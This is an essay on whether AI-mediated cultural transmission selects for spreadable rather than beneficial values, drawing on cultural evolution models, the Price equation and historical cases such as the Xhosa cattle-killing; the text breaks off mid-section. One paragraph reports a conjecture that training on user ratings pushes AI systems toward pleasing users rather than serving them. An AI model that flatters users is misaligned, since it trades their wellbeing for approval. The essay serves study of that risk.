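# Will AI-mediated cultural transmission select for spreadable values rather than beneficial ones?

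## What would it mean for spreadable values to beat beneficial ones?

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, practices and values change as people learn them from one another, keep or drop them, and pass them on. Artificial intelligence now influences that process. Recommenders choose and order what people see online, chat assistants answer their questions, and generative models produce text and images that circulate alongside human work. A value can spread because people notice it and repeat it easily, whether or not it benefits those who hold it. The worry is that AI makes this more common. Testing that worry requires defining benefit and measuring spread, and it isn't obvious how to do either.

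This literature usually follows Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, in defining culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social transmission. Heyes, in *Culture* (2020), notes that some biologists use the word more narrowly, either for socially learned behaviour that is typical of a group or for behaviour that also improves over successive rounds of learning. The broad definition suits values best, since a value can pass from one person to another without becoming typical of any group or improving. A cultural variant is any belief, practice or value that people can learn from others and that competes with alternatives. Its host is the person, group or AI system that carries it.

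Culture evolves when it shows variation, transmission and selection. Suppose some people in a town think a borrower should repay a friend with a little extra, while others think the extra insults the friend. That difference is variation. Children and newcomers learn one view or the other from the people around them, which is transmission. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines selection as a variant becoming more or less common because people adopt the variants at different rates. Chance can also make a variant more or less common, which researchers call drift.

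Selection can produce good results without anyone judging well. Heyes imagines animals that fish grubs out of tree trunks, some with fat straight twigs and some with thin bent ones. A juvenile copies whichever adult she saw just before her first attempt. Hungry animals look at food, so the adult with more grubs is watched more, and the better twig spreads even though no juvenile has compared the two. This depends on attention following the food. If the worse twig were brightly coloured, the same copying habit could spread it instead.

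Human copying has its own regularities, which researchers call biases. As *Trusting the experts* explains, "bias" is used here in the statistical sense of a systematic departure from copying at random, and does not imply a mistake. Content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others respect, even in matters unrelated to their success. Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority disproportionately, so that if 70% of a group does something, a learner is more than 70% likely to do it too. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of experiments in which all three biases appear.

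### Beneficial in which sense?

Richerson and Boyd give a reason to expect beneficial beliefs to spread. People are more likely to imitate those who survive or become socially prominent, so beliefs that help with either will tend to spread. But a belief can help with one at the expense of the other.

"Beneficial" can mean at least four things here. A value may raise its holders' biological fitness, helping them survive and have more children. It may bring group success, so that groups with the value outlast or outgrow groups without it, or are imitated by them. It may improve its holders' wellbeing, which is how well their lives go for them. Or it may have their reflective endorsement, meaning that they would keep it after thinking it over with good information, including information about how they came to have it.

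Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that learning from the successful could lower the number of births by spreading the value of putting a career first and having few children late. If becoming prestigious competes with raising children, then the people whom others copy have small families, and the preference for small families spreads while its holders leave fewer descendants. Nettle presents this as a candidate explanation for the historical fall in family size. Such a value fails on biological fitness, but it can pass or fail on the other three senses of "beneficial". It may bring group success, since a country full of ambitious professionals may grow rich and find imitators abroad. It may reduce wellbeing, as when a surgeon who lives by it is exhausted for twenty years. The same surgeon may still endorse it on reflection, saying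 at sixty, fully aware of the toll, that the work was worth it.

Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, argues that theorists have gone wrong by conflating two ways a learned behaviour can become common. Its holders may have more children, or they may attract more learners, and these processes can lead to different outcomes. Competition between groups always involves selection through learners but not always selection through children. Evidence that a value helped a group win therefore does not show that it helped the group's members have children, let alone that they were happy.

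For feeds and chatbots, the most important senses of "beneficial" are wellbeing and reflective endorsement, since few people judge a recommender by its effect on reproduction. Both are harder to measure than number of children. Much of the disagreement about whether a technology harms its users comes from people using different senses of "beneficial" without noticing. Brinkmann and colleagues make a related distinction between what users engage with, what they prefer, and what is good for them.

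### Reach, adoption and dropping out

"Spread" also covers four different things. Reach is the number of people exposed to a variant. Adoption is taking up the value as one's own, which is more than seeing, liking or sharing it. Abandonment is dropping the value later, and passing on is exposing someone else to it while holding it. Cultural fitness combines these into the number of new hosts a variant gains in a period, minus the number who drop it, per existing host.

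The abandonment of values usually gets too little attention. People can give up a value and take it up again, whereas an organism keeps its genes for life. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson modeled this mathematically and found that a trait's success depends on both how well it spreads and how well people retain it. Some traits in the model spread and disappear quickly, a pattern they regard as specific to culture.

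In an invented example, each holder of value A reaches 10 people in a period, 3% of those people adopt it, and 10% of existing holders drop it. That makes 0.30 new holders per existing holder, less 0.10 lost, for a net gain of 0.20. Each holder of value B reaches only 3 people, but 8% of them adopt it and only 4% of existing holders drop it, so the net gain is also 0.20 (0.24 less 0.04). A grows as fast as B because it reaches more people, even though B persuades a larger share of the people it reaches and keeps more of its holders. If a recommender doubled the reach of both values, A would grow faster, with a net gain of 0.50 against 0.44 for B.

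| Invented case | People reached per holder | Share who adopt | Share of holders who drop it | Net gain per holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value A | 10 | 3% | 10% | +0.20 |
| Value B | 3 | 8% | 4% | +0.20 |
| Value A, reach doubled | 20 | 3% | 10% | +0.50 |
| Value B, reach doubled | 6 | 8% | 4% | +0.44 |

If A's reach doubles and nothing else changes, including how easily people are persuaded, A gains 0.50 holders per existing holder each period, while B still gains 0.20. Starting from 1,000 holders each, A has about 57,700 after ten periods and B has about 6,200, assuming A doesn't start to run out of new people. For B to grow as fast as A without more reach, its adoption rate would have to rise from 8% to 18%.

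In the last row, the recommender doubles the reach of both values, and A pulls ahead. A relies on a larger inflow to offset its larger losses, and extra reach multiplies the inflow without changing the losses. A technology that increases everyone's reach equally can therefore favour values that people take up lightly and soon drop. This result depends on the numbers chosen here, and it would reverse if the value that people kept longer also had the larger inflow.

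The example includes passing a value on in its figure for reach. That is about right in ordinary life, where a person who never mentions a value exposes few others to it. A recommender weakens the link between passing on and reach, because it can show one post to a million strangers without the author doing anything more.

### The Price equation

The arithmetic so far does not include benefit. For each value *i*, let *b* be its benefit score, in whichever sense of benefit one has chosen, and let *q* be the share of all holders who hold it. Let *w* be the number of holders next period per current holder, including those who kept the value, so that a net gain of 0.20 means *w* = 1.20. This adds one to every cultural fitness figure, which does not affect the comparison between values. A bar over a letter means the average over all holders, and a prime marks next period's figure.

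The value's new share is q′ = qw/w̄. The change in average benefit is the new average minus the old one, and it splits in two:

Δb̄ = Σq′b′ − Σqb = Σ(q′ − q)b + Σq′(b′ − b)

Substituting for q′ gives the form in which most people meet it:

Δb̄ = Cov(w, b)/w̄ + E(wΔb)/w̄

This is the Price equation, which George Price worked out around 1970. The derivation follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012). The covariance term measures selection. It is positive when more beneficial values gain holders faster, zero when spread and benefit are uncorrelated, and negative when less beneficial values spread faster. The other term measures transmission. Δb is the change in benefit from a value as people hold it now to the version that descends from it, and the average gives more weight to values with more descendants. Dividing by w̄ only corrects for overall growth in the number of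 holders.

Suppose that, of the two invented values, A scores 2 out of 10 on wellbeing and B scores 6, with equal numbers of holders, so the average is 4. If both have a *w* of 1.20, the covariance is zero and the average does not change. If only A's reach doubles, its *w* rises to 1.50. The covariance is then −0.30 and w̄ is 1.35, so average benefit falls by about 0.22 in one period. But if people also soften A as they repeat it, so that it scores 2.5 in the next period, the transmission term is +0.28. Average benefit then rises by about 0.06, even though selection still favours the worse value.

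Frank stresses that the transmission term includes everything the selection term leaves out, even lightning strikes. A value can become less beneficial to its holders because the world has changed. Pride in a well-trained memory may be less useful once an assistant can look everything up, and that loss would appear in the transmission term even though nobody had changed the value itself.

Critics have called the equation empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield describe it as equivalent to a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that it is an identity, and had used the word "tautology" before them. The equation holds for any two populations linked by descent, so it cannot be wrong. It also cannot forecast, because the next period's covariance may be quite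 different. But it can separate two things that look alike from outside.

Nettle showed that a trait can become more common even when selection doesn't favour it. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner picking up a song style from five people in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but forgot the hard parts. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs are almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, had no effect in the second and favoured complexity in the third. So finding that the values of heavy AI users had become worse for them would not, by itself, show that AI had selected the worse values.

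The same separation helps us interpret experiments. In a transmission chain, each participant passes on what they received to exactly one successor. All the fitnesses are therefore equal and the covariance is zero by design, so any change along the chain comes from transmission. We can use such an experiment to learn how people or language models alter a story, but not which of two stories more people would choose to read.

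A more serious objection than emptiness is that *w* may not exist. Counting descendants requires knowing who learned from whom. Nettle points out that when two colleagues send a draft back and forth, each changes the other's mind several times and neither is the ancestor. He says people reshape their moral judgements and political preferences, among other things, in this way throughout their lives. His other example is a populist policy that appeals on first hearing but loses its appeal when people debate it. Its fitness is high if one measures first attraction and low if one measures survival in debate, and how common it becomes depends on the ratio of sound bites to reasoned conversations. In Strimling and colleagues' model, however, a single index of success works when people have many opportunities to learn, though it may be logically impossible when they have few. Even modellers who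 are comfortable with the idea of fitness disagree on what to count. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) counts both offspring and imitators as an agent's descendants, which is the mixture Micheletti wants to avoid, and notes that the literature contains many conflicting definitions.

The sensible approach is to treat cultural fitness as a summary and to look at reach, adoption and abandonment separately wherever the evidence allows, since those could at least be recorded.

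### Where AI enters

More exactly, the question is whether AI makes the covariance between spread and benefit smaller or negative, and whether AI systems change values, for better or worse, when they pass them on. Harmful practices spread long before computers, so we should compare the covariance with what it would have been without AI, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Brinkmann and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since it is hard to separate the effect of ranking algorithms from that of institutions, older technology and people's own choices.

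"Machine Culture" uses its title term for culture that machines mediate or generate, and argues that intelligent machines alter variation, transmission and selection all at once. AI could affect values through each of these three processes.

Recommenders mostly affect reach. They add no new variants, as Brinkmann and colleagues observe, but they influence which ones survive, both by picking items and by suggesting whom to follow. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) likewise distinguishes what people share from who shares with whom. Chat assistants affect adoption and abandonment because people learn from them much as they learn from a teacher. They also affect the transmission term because they reword and summarise what they pass on. Generated media add variation, since a model can produce many versions of a message, and the one that catches on may be one that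 no human would have written.

People also select among machines, by choosing one product over another and by rating answers, which companies use to train models in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that this creates pressure to please. They tentatively conjecture that market demand will multiply apps that appeal to users but are only sometimes good for them. They also note that companies design many algorithms to maximise engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, because it brings in revenue. Engagement does give some information about what users value. They call for research on when maximising it raises users' welfare and when it lowers it, which amounts to finding the sign of the covariance.

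Machine influence need not be bad. The quality of professional players' decisions in the board game Go hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of the machine's moves and also developed new ones that neither humans nor AlphaGo had played before. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes a related laboratory experiment with 15 populations of people only and 15 that included three machines in the first of five generations. Machine strategies could persist among the people after the machines had gone, provided that people seldom found them unaided but could easily learn and transmit them. These results suggest that machines can add useful variation to human culture, but they are weaker evidence about values, because a Go player who adopts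 a bad move finds out by losing games, while someone who adopts a bad value may get no such signal for years.

More recent work extends the framework. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, apply it to generative models, recommenders and language models, and put more emphasis on the loop in which people select AI systems that then shape people's preferences. *Memetic Capture* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing how AI displaces humans as makers of culture, as selectors of it and as conversation partners. It treats the last as the most profound because people work out their values largely by talking to one another. This argument is related to the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue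 that better descriptions of a culture come with worse forecasts, because the language models that researchers use to describe the culture also influence it.

### Words, opinions and values

Much of what researchers can easily record does not amount to a value. They can log which post someone clicked, which phrases appear in their emails, or how they answer a survey question just after talking with a chatbot.

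Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, models people as filtering new information by how well it fits with what they have already acquired. Goals and norms determine what counts as fitting, and so they regulate what else a person takes on. If values work this way, a person can change many of their words and opinions while their values stay the same. Someone who opposed organ donation may come to support it after an assistant explains how doctors establish death. The value behind their opinion, say a wish to help strangers without being deceived about the risks, may not have changed, and may be the reason the explanation worked. Similarly, someone may write more politely because an assistant drafts their letters, without becoming any kinder.

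A change in the value itself should show up across more subjects. A person who came to rank personal success above duty to their parents would probably answer differently about care homes, moving abroad and lending money to a brother, even on subjects they had never discussed with an AI. The change should also last after the exposure ends and persist when acting on the value requires some sacrifice. That evidence takes months or years to collect, much longer than the minute needed for a survey at the end of a chat.

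Changes in wording may still matter later. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine-written language as another input into ordinary language change, and examines when the variants that people and institutions select become norms. In Jansson's scheme a norm is itself a filter, so if an expression that chatbots used often became the proper way to discuss a subject, it could affect which values people find easy to hold. To establish that, a study would have to track whether the same people's choices changed after their wording did.

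## How do harmful practices and beliefs spread without AI?

A maladaptive cultural trait is a practice or belief that spreads even though it lowers the survival or reproduction of the people who adopt it. People adopted such traits long before computers existed, and most of the theory explaining how dates from the 1970s and 1980s. The theory starts from the fact that a child gets genes only from two parents but can learn a habit from anyone.

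### Learning from people other than one's parents

If children learned only from their parents, a practice that made families smaller would tend to die out, because the parents who followed it would have fewer children to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes the classic example of such a practice spreading, from a 1981 book by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. Italian women went from having about five children each to about two. Natural selection is an implausible cause, since these women could surely have raised more than two children to healthy adulthood. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women picked up the preference for small families from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation.

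An invented example shows how much of this learning is needed. Suppose a few mothers in a town have two children each, everyone else has five, and children copy their own mother unless somebody else wins them over. For the small-family preference to keep its share of the next generation, each mother who holds it has to pass it to five children, her own two and three from other families. If she wins over four from other families, its share grows by a fifth.

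Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found that cultural transmission could overcome natural selection only if women were willing to adopt the small-family preference when few people around them held it. It could not if women adopted whichever preference was most common around them. Conformity therefore protects a population against new harmful practices, though it presumably also makes established ones harder to replace.

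Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that evolution left people open to outside influence because learning from people other than their parents is beneficial on average. If one person discovers a better way to fish, everyone who copies it gains. It is also easier to see who has succeeded than to work out why. This makes prestige bias, the tendency to copy successful people, useful, but it also means that people copy habits that had nothing to do with the success. A farmer who copies the best yam grower in the village may copy the planting date, the spacing and the charm hanging on the gate, because she can't tell which of them matters. Useless and harmful habits therefore spread along with useful ones. *Explaining unintended developments with cultural selection theory* (Fog, 2003) gives a similar example, in which a radio host plays a song for its catchy tune and so spreads the political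 message in its words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection can favour copying prestigious people even if it sometimes goes badly, provided that those who do it are fitter on average than those who copy at random or not at all. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* likewise treats maladaptive traits as a side effect of getting useful information with little effort.

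### When a useless treatment spreads better than a cure

Harmful practices can spread even without prestige. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled sick people who copy treatments from one another regardless of who is using them or whether they work. The modellers thought this realistic because a bystander can hardly tell whether a neighbour has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. Users do judge the treatment on themselves, and they give it up sooner if they recover more slowly.

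In the simplest version, people fall ill once and display the treatment only while ill. Its cultural fitness is then

w = a₁ / (m + n + h + t + s)

Here *w* is the total number of people one user converts over the whole time of use, unlike the net gain per period used earlier. A treatment spreads if *w* is above 1. A sick user converts *a₁* people a year. The denominator adds up the rates at which users stop displaying the treatment by dying of other causes (*m*) or of the illness (*n*), abandoning the treatment (*h*), recovering because of it (*t*, which is negative for a harmful treatment) or recovering naturally (*s*). The abandonment rate is h = re^(−a(s+t)), where *r* is the highest possible rate and *a* sets how steeply abandonment falls as recovery speeds up.

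When a treatment works, fewer people give up on it, which helps it spread. But its users also recover sooner and stop using it, so other people have less chance to see it and copy it.

With the paper's main values, a sick user converts 12 people a year, natural recovery takes two months on average, and deaths are rare. Users abandon a useless treatment at a rate of 2 a year, so the denominator is 8.02 and *w* is 1.50. For a treatment that doubles the recovery rate, abandonment falls to 0.10 a year, but faster recovery raises the denominator to 12.12 and *w* drops to 0.99. So the useless treatment spreads while the effective one slowly dies out. A treatment that halves the recovery rate has a *w* of 1.00, about the same as the effective one.

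These numbers depend partly on the modellers' choices. They set *r* so that *w* would peak at exactly zero efficacy. In general, *w* peaks where s + t = ln(ar)/a. With their values this is 6, and natural recovery already supplies all 6. The most successful treatment would slow recovery by nearly a quarter if patients gave up half as readily, and speed it up by the same amount if they gave up twice as readily. Greater patience with bad treatments therefore selects for worse ones. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people are most patient when social norms favour a traditional remedy or when it was costly to learn.

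The assumption that healthy people display nothing matters even more. The paper's general formulas and main values give these results for other cases:

| Treatment | One illness, only the sick display it | One illness, healthy users also display it | Repeated illness, only the sick display it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the recovery rate | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Has no effect | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
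| Doubles the recovery rate | 0.99 | 11.27 | 15.40 |

In the middle column, healthy users convert only a tenth as many people a year as sick ones, but the cure still spreads far more than the useless treatment because its users stay loyal to it for years. Each healthy user needs to convert only about one person every 16 years for the cure to overtake the useless treatment. In the last column, people fall ill again after about six months of health, and those who stayed loyal to the cure visibly use it each time. The useless treatment spreads more than the cure only when people who have recovered convert almost no one and rarely relapse, which may be true of snakebite but isn't true of back pain.

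Tanaka and colleagues predict that treatments people display only when sick will be less effective than those they also display when healthy. They also accept that only effective treatments would spread if people strongly preferred to copy them, and that conversation might sometimes counteract the spread of ineffective ones because patients could ask one another what helped.

Conversation has its own bias, however. In *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. Trial participants lost about 7 kg on average in six months, while reviewers reported losing about 25 kg. At that point 93% of reviewers (64 of 69) said they had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of participants in one trial (19 of 71). The gap was similar in each tenth of the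 reviews from 1996 to 2012, so bursts of fake reviews are an unlikely explanation. People asked to choose between two diets favoured the one with typical Amazon reviews over the one whose reviews matched the trial results. The most likely reason for the gap is that people who do well are keener to say so. Some patients recover whatever they take, so almost any remedy can gain success stories this way.

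### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, began to report messages from the dead, who promised to rise and bring new, healthy herds if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) reports that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed during the next thirteen months, slaughtering some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. Almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers and to black clients of the Cape government.

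The prophecy came during an epidemic of lungsickness, a form of cattle pneumonia that had arrived by ship in 1853. Neither quarantine nor burning the pasture stopped it. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Many owners were already slaughtering their animals before the disease could kill them. The Xhosa had also lost land in a series of frontier wars, and British troops had burned their crops in the most recent one. A new governor, Sir George Grey, was placing magistrates over their chiefs.

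In *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, Peires (1986) compared the chiefdoms to see how those who killed their cattle differed from those who refused. Chief Anta's herds escaped lungsickness, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part. Chief Feni opposed the movement until April 1857, when the disease reached his own cattle, and then began to kill them even though the prophecies had already failed. Peires concludes that the disease was necessary but not sufficient. The Mfengu, allies of the Cape Colony, lost 90% or more of their cattle in places, yet virtually all of them refused to kill the rest. Land loss doesn't explain the pattern either, since three of the chiefs who led the killing had lost no land in the last war. Religion doesn't explain it, since several leading unbelievers had no sympathy for Christianity and firmly believed in witchcraft.

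The theory of copying fits parts of this history. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, backed the prophecy with his great authority. Most people never visited Nongqawuse and had to rely on conflicting reports. Mjuza, the son of an earlier prophet, was ready to believe her until he visited her and decided she was a fake. The patients in Tanaka and colleagues' model drop a remedy when it fails, but believers here took failure as a reason to go further. When the dead did not rise in August 1856, Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza blamed those who had kept their cattle. The movement survived three more failed dates before it collapsed in May 1857.

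Historians and others dispute much of the story. Grey blamed a conspiracy by the chiefs to start a war, while many Xhosa have blamed a plot by Grey. In *The Late Great Plot*, Peires rejects the official theory that the chiefs planned the killing, though he grants that many documents seem to support it. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) describes the killing as a cull to stop the disease. That fits the early killing, when Sarhili reportedly slaughtered only infected herds, but it does not explain why people also destroyed grain. The University of Cape Town's *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022) reports criticisms by the historian Helen Bradford. She thinks earlier accounts lost sight of Nongqawuse herself and of what the prophecies criticised in Xhosa society, but Peires disputes her reading.

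The figures should also be treated with some caution. South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement* warns that most of the surviving sources come from colonial archives. Peires takes the number of cattle from a colonial official's letter and cites a Cape newspaper and a bishop for the deaths, though he says both agree with his own estimates. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. Lungsickness would have killed some of those animals anyway, so even an exact count would overstate how many died because of the belief.

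### Kuru and small families

The Fore of Papua New Guinea's highlands ate their dead relatives as part of mourning, and so passed on kuru, a fatal brain disease. It killed mostly women and children, who ate most of the infectious tissue. Researchers have recorded roughly 2,700 deaths since 1957. Symptoms could take decades to appear, so nobody could connect an illness with a particular funeral, and many Fore blamed sorcerers. The practice ended around 1960 under pressure from the Australian colonial authorities and missionaries. The anthropologist William Arens argued in 1979 that there was no reliable eyewitness evidence of cannibalism, but most specialists accept the Fore's own accounts, which fit the absence of kuru among people born after the practice stopped.

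Kuru is a less clear example of harmful culture spreading than it looks. The disease probably entered Fore funerals only in the early twentieth century, when the custom was already established. The Fore had adopted a practice that was fairly safe at the time and only later became deadly. In the Price equation, that loss belongs in the transmission term, because the practice did not spread at the expense of safer ones.

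Falling family size is much better measured, but people disagree about whether it is a harm. Richerson and Boyd, in a passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, call the collapse of fertility in modern societies a spectacular maladaptation. They are probably right in terms of biological fitness. Two well-provided children can sometimes produce more grandchildren than five neglected ones, but this is unlikely to hold across a population that could have raised far more children in good health. Still, a small-family norm, like the habit of putting a career first, can lower people's biological fitness while improving their wellbeing, and they may endorse it on reflection. The cattle-killing, by contrast, harmed the survival, wellbeing and group success of the people who adopted it.

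### What limits the damage

One limit is that people can find things out for themselves. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump in an environment that occasionally changes. Some snerdwumps put effort into learning what works now. Others avoid that effort by copying a member of the previous generation, but risk learning something outdated.

Suppose the right behaviour gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0, learning which is right reduces fitness by 0.5, and the environment has a 10% chance of being reshuffled each generation. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.5. The first copier does better, at 1.9, because nearly everyone available to copy has recently learned which behaviour is right for themselves. As copying spreads, the information being copied gets older, and when about 89% of the population copies, a copier's fitness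 has also fallen to 1.5. If everyone copied, it would fall to 1, no better than guessing.

Rogers used the model to show that culture can evolve without making a population any fitter. But the model also implies a lower limit on fitness. If copiers' fitness fell below 1.5, individual learners would leave more offspring and become common again. This limit depends on somebody being able to check a belief or practice without giving up too much, and in Rogers's model the correction happens only as fast as genetic evolution. Mjuza could check by visiting the prophetess, but a Fore mourner would have had to run a fifty-year trial, which was impossible.

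Harm can also stop a variant by removing the hosts who would pass it on. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for this in disease:

R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

R₀ is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A host infects others at rate β, dies of other causes at rate μ, dies of the infection at rate α and recovers at rate γ. Virulence here means α. If killing hosts faster brought the pathogen nothing, the mildest strain would always spread best. But a strain that multiplies faster inside its host may be both deadlier and more contagious, so that β rises with α. When β rises by less and less, R₀ peaks at the level of virulence where

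dβ/dα = β / (μ + α + γ)

Beyond that point, the extra transmission no longer makes up for the shorter infection. For example, if β is proportional to the square root of α, and μ and γ add up to 0.1, R₀ is highest when α is 0.1. A strain four times or a quarter as deadly would infect a fifth fewer people. The best-known case is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to kill rabbits. The original strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected, and within a few years strains of intermediate lethality had largely replaced it.

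Mathematically, the analogy with culture is very close. Tanaka and colleagues' formula has the same form, with a rate of conversion in the numerator and the rates at which hosts drop out in the denominator. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, used one model for both learned traits and traits acquired by infection. The analogy also explains why learning from parents tends to be safer. A variant that passes only from parent to child needs its host to have children, while one that passes between peers can spread even if its host has none. A small-family norm resembles the parasites that sterilise their hosts but leave them otherwise healthy, since people who follow the norm live long lives around others who might copy them.

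The analogy is weak in other ways. The trade-off exists only if harming the host increases transmission, and for most beliefs nobody has shown that it does. The useless treatment is an exception, because people who stay ill longer display it for longer. People can also decide to give up a belief, but not an infection, and Fog notes that they may plan cultural innovations, whereas genetic mutations are unplanned. A belief can also keep spreading after its host dies. A martyr may win more converts than a living preacher, and people can adopt ideas from a book centuries after its author's death.

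Competition between groups can also remove harmful practices. In cultural group selection, variants spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. This requires lasting differences between groups, which conformity and the punishment of dissenters help to preserve but migration tends to erode. The process is usually slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that a practice would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread if groups had to displace one another in conflict, though it should spread faster if groups copy successful neighbours.

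Group selection works only against practices that weaken the group. A custom that sends young men to die in raids may persist because the raids succeed. It is also easy to overestimate how much a harmful belief contributed to a group's defeat. The Xhosa lost their land after the cattle-killing, but they had already been fighting colonial expansion for nearly eighty years against a better-armed enemy.

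### Is maladaptive culture common?

The models show that harmful practices can spread, not that they often do. Tanaka and colleagues did not fit their model to data on any treatment's spread. They cite reported remedies such as eating a vulture for syphilis and tying a scorpion to a stung finger, but don't give figures for how many people used them. Their best figure comes from Malaysia, where the authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because the products were unsafe or ineffective. That figure counts applications, not patients, and doesn't separate dangerous products from those that were only ineffective.

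De Barra and colleagues have better data, but only on how far reviews exaggerated the effects of the Atkins diet. That diet did help people in the trials lose weight, so it isn't an example of a useless treatment. They also regard poor medicine as an anomaly, since what people learn from others is generally reliable, even on other complex problems where feedback is slow or partly random. Traditional medicine also had successes, including early forms of smallpox inoculation and the plant remedy that led to the malaria drug artemisinin.

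Tanaka and colleagues put more weight on how easily people can judge results. They expect few useless practices in foraging, where anyone can see who comes home with food, and more in medicine, where recovery has many causes. Fog similarly argues that a false belief can spread as fast as a true one if nobody can readily disprove it and its holders do just as well in life. Many values fit this description, because people can't see how their lives would have gone if they had held different ones.

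None of these works takes a random sample of a society's practices and measures what share harm the people who follow them. Until someone does, the judgement that harmful practices are common is based on striking cases, which people remember and retell for much the same reasons that they spread striking beliefs.

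## What do people prefer to copy, and from whom?

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first transmission chain experiments, which worked like the game of telephone. Each person wrote down what they remembered of the previous person's version of a text. The texts became much shorter, and people changed what was left to fit what they already knew. English participants who read Native American folk tales, for instance, dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced those events with familiar ones. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes how researchers now use these chains to compare kinds of content. If two texts are equally long and complicated, but one survives the chain much better, people probably have a content bias towards whatever it contains.

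### What survives retelling

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, used the method to test whether people pass on information about social life better than other information. Ten chains of four people passed along three short paragraphs. One was about Nancy, a student who is pregnant by her married professor. Another listed facts about Nancy's degree, her parents' jobs and her career plans, and the third described Denver. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, reproduces the texts. Mesoudi and his colleagues divided each paragraph into propositions (roughly, single claims such as "the professor is married") and counted how many survived each retelling. People passed on more of the paragraph about the affair than of either of the others, and did so more accurately.

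That comparison was a little unfair, because the affair was a story and the other paragraphs were lists of facts. So the researchers ran another ten chains in which every text was a sequence of causes and effects. In one text, Nancy's alarm clock breaks and she misses a lecture. In another, Colorado's dry summers cause forest fires, and the smoke adds to global warming. The researchers also added a dull social story in which Nancy gets lost on her way to a swimming pool and asks an old man for directions, and he asks a bus driver. The swimming-pool story survived as well as the affair, and both survived better than the alarm clock and the forest fires. People seemed to favour information about people dealing with one another, whether or not it was scandalous.

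With so few texts, the result could depend on quirks of the stories. The Edinburgh thesis points out that Nancy reaches the pool but misses the lecture, so people may prefer stories in which the heroine succeeds. It tested this and found no significant difference between success and failure. But it didn't find a clear advantage for social stories either, and people recalled the affair far better than the trip to the pool.

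*Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) tested how well people preserve real urban legends when retelling them. Sixty people in 20 chains of three retold a legend about social relationships, one about physical danger, one that combined the two, and a passage on how Cheddar Gorge formed. They preserved the social and combined legends best, then the dangerous ones, then the gorge passage. Adding danger to a social legend did not help it survive. One legend said that a gang had "apparently" attacked a boy. Most chains that retold it soon dropped "apparently", and some of them changed "attacked" to "stabbed" or "murdered". In another legend, a boss takes his secretary to lunch. One participant accidentally made the boss a woman, and the next changed the boss back to a man.

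People also tend to favor bad news when they retell stories. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 92 chains of four people pass along a story that mixed good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people described the ambiguous events more and more negatively as the story moved along the chain.

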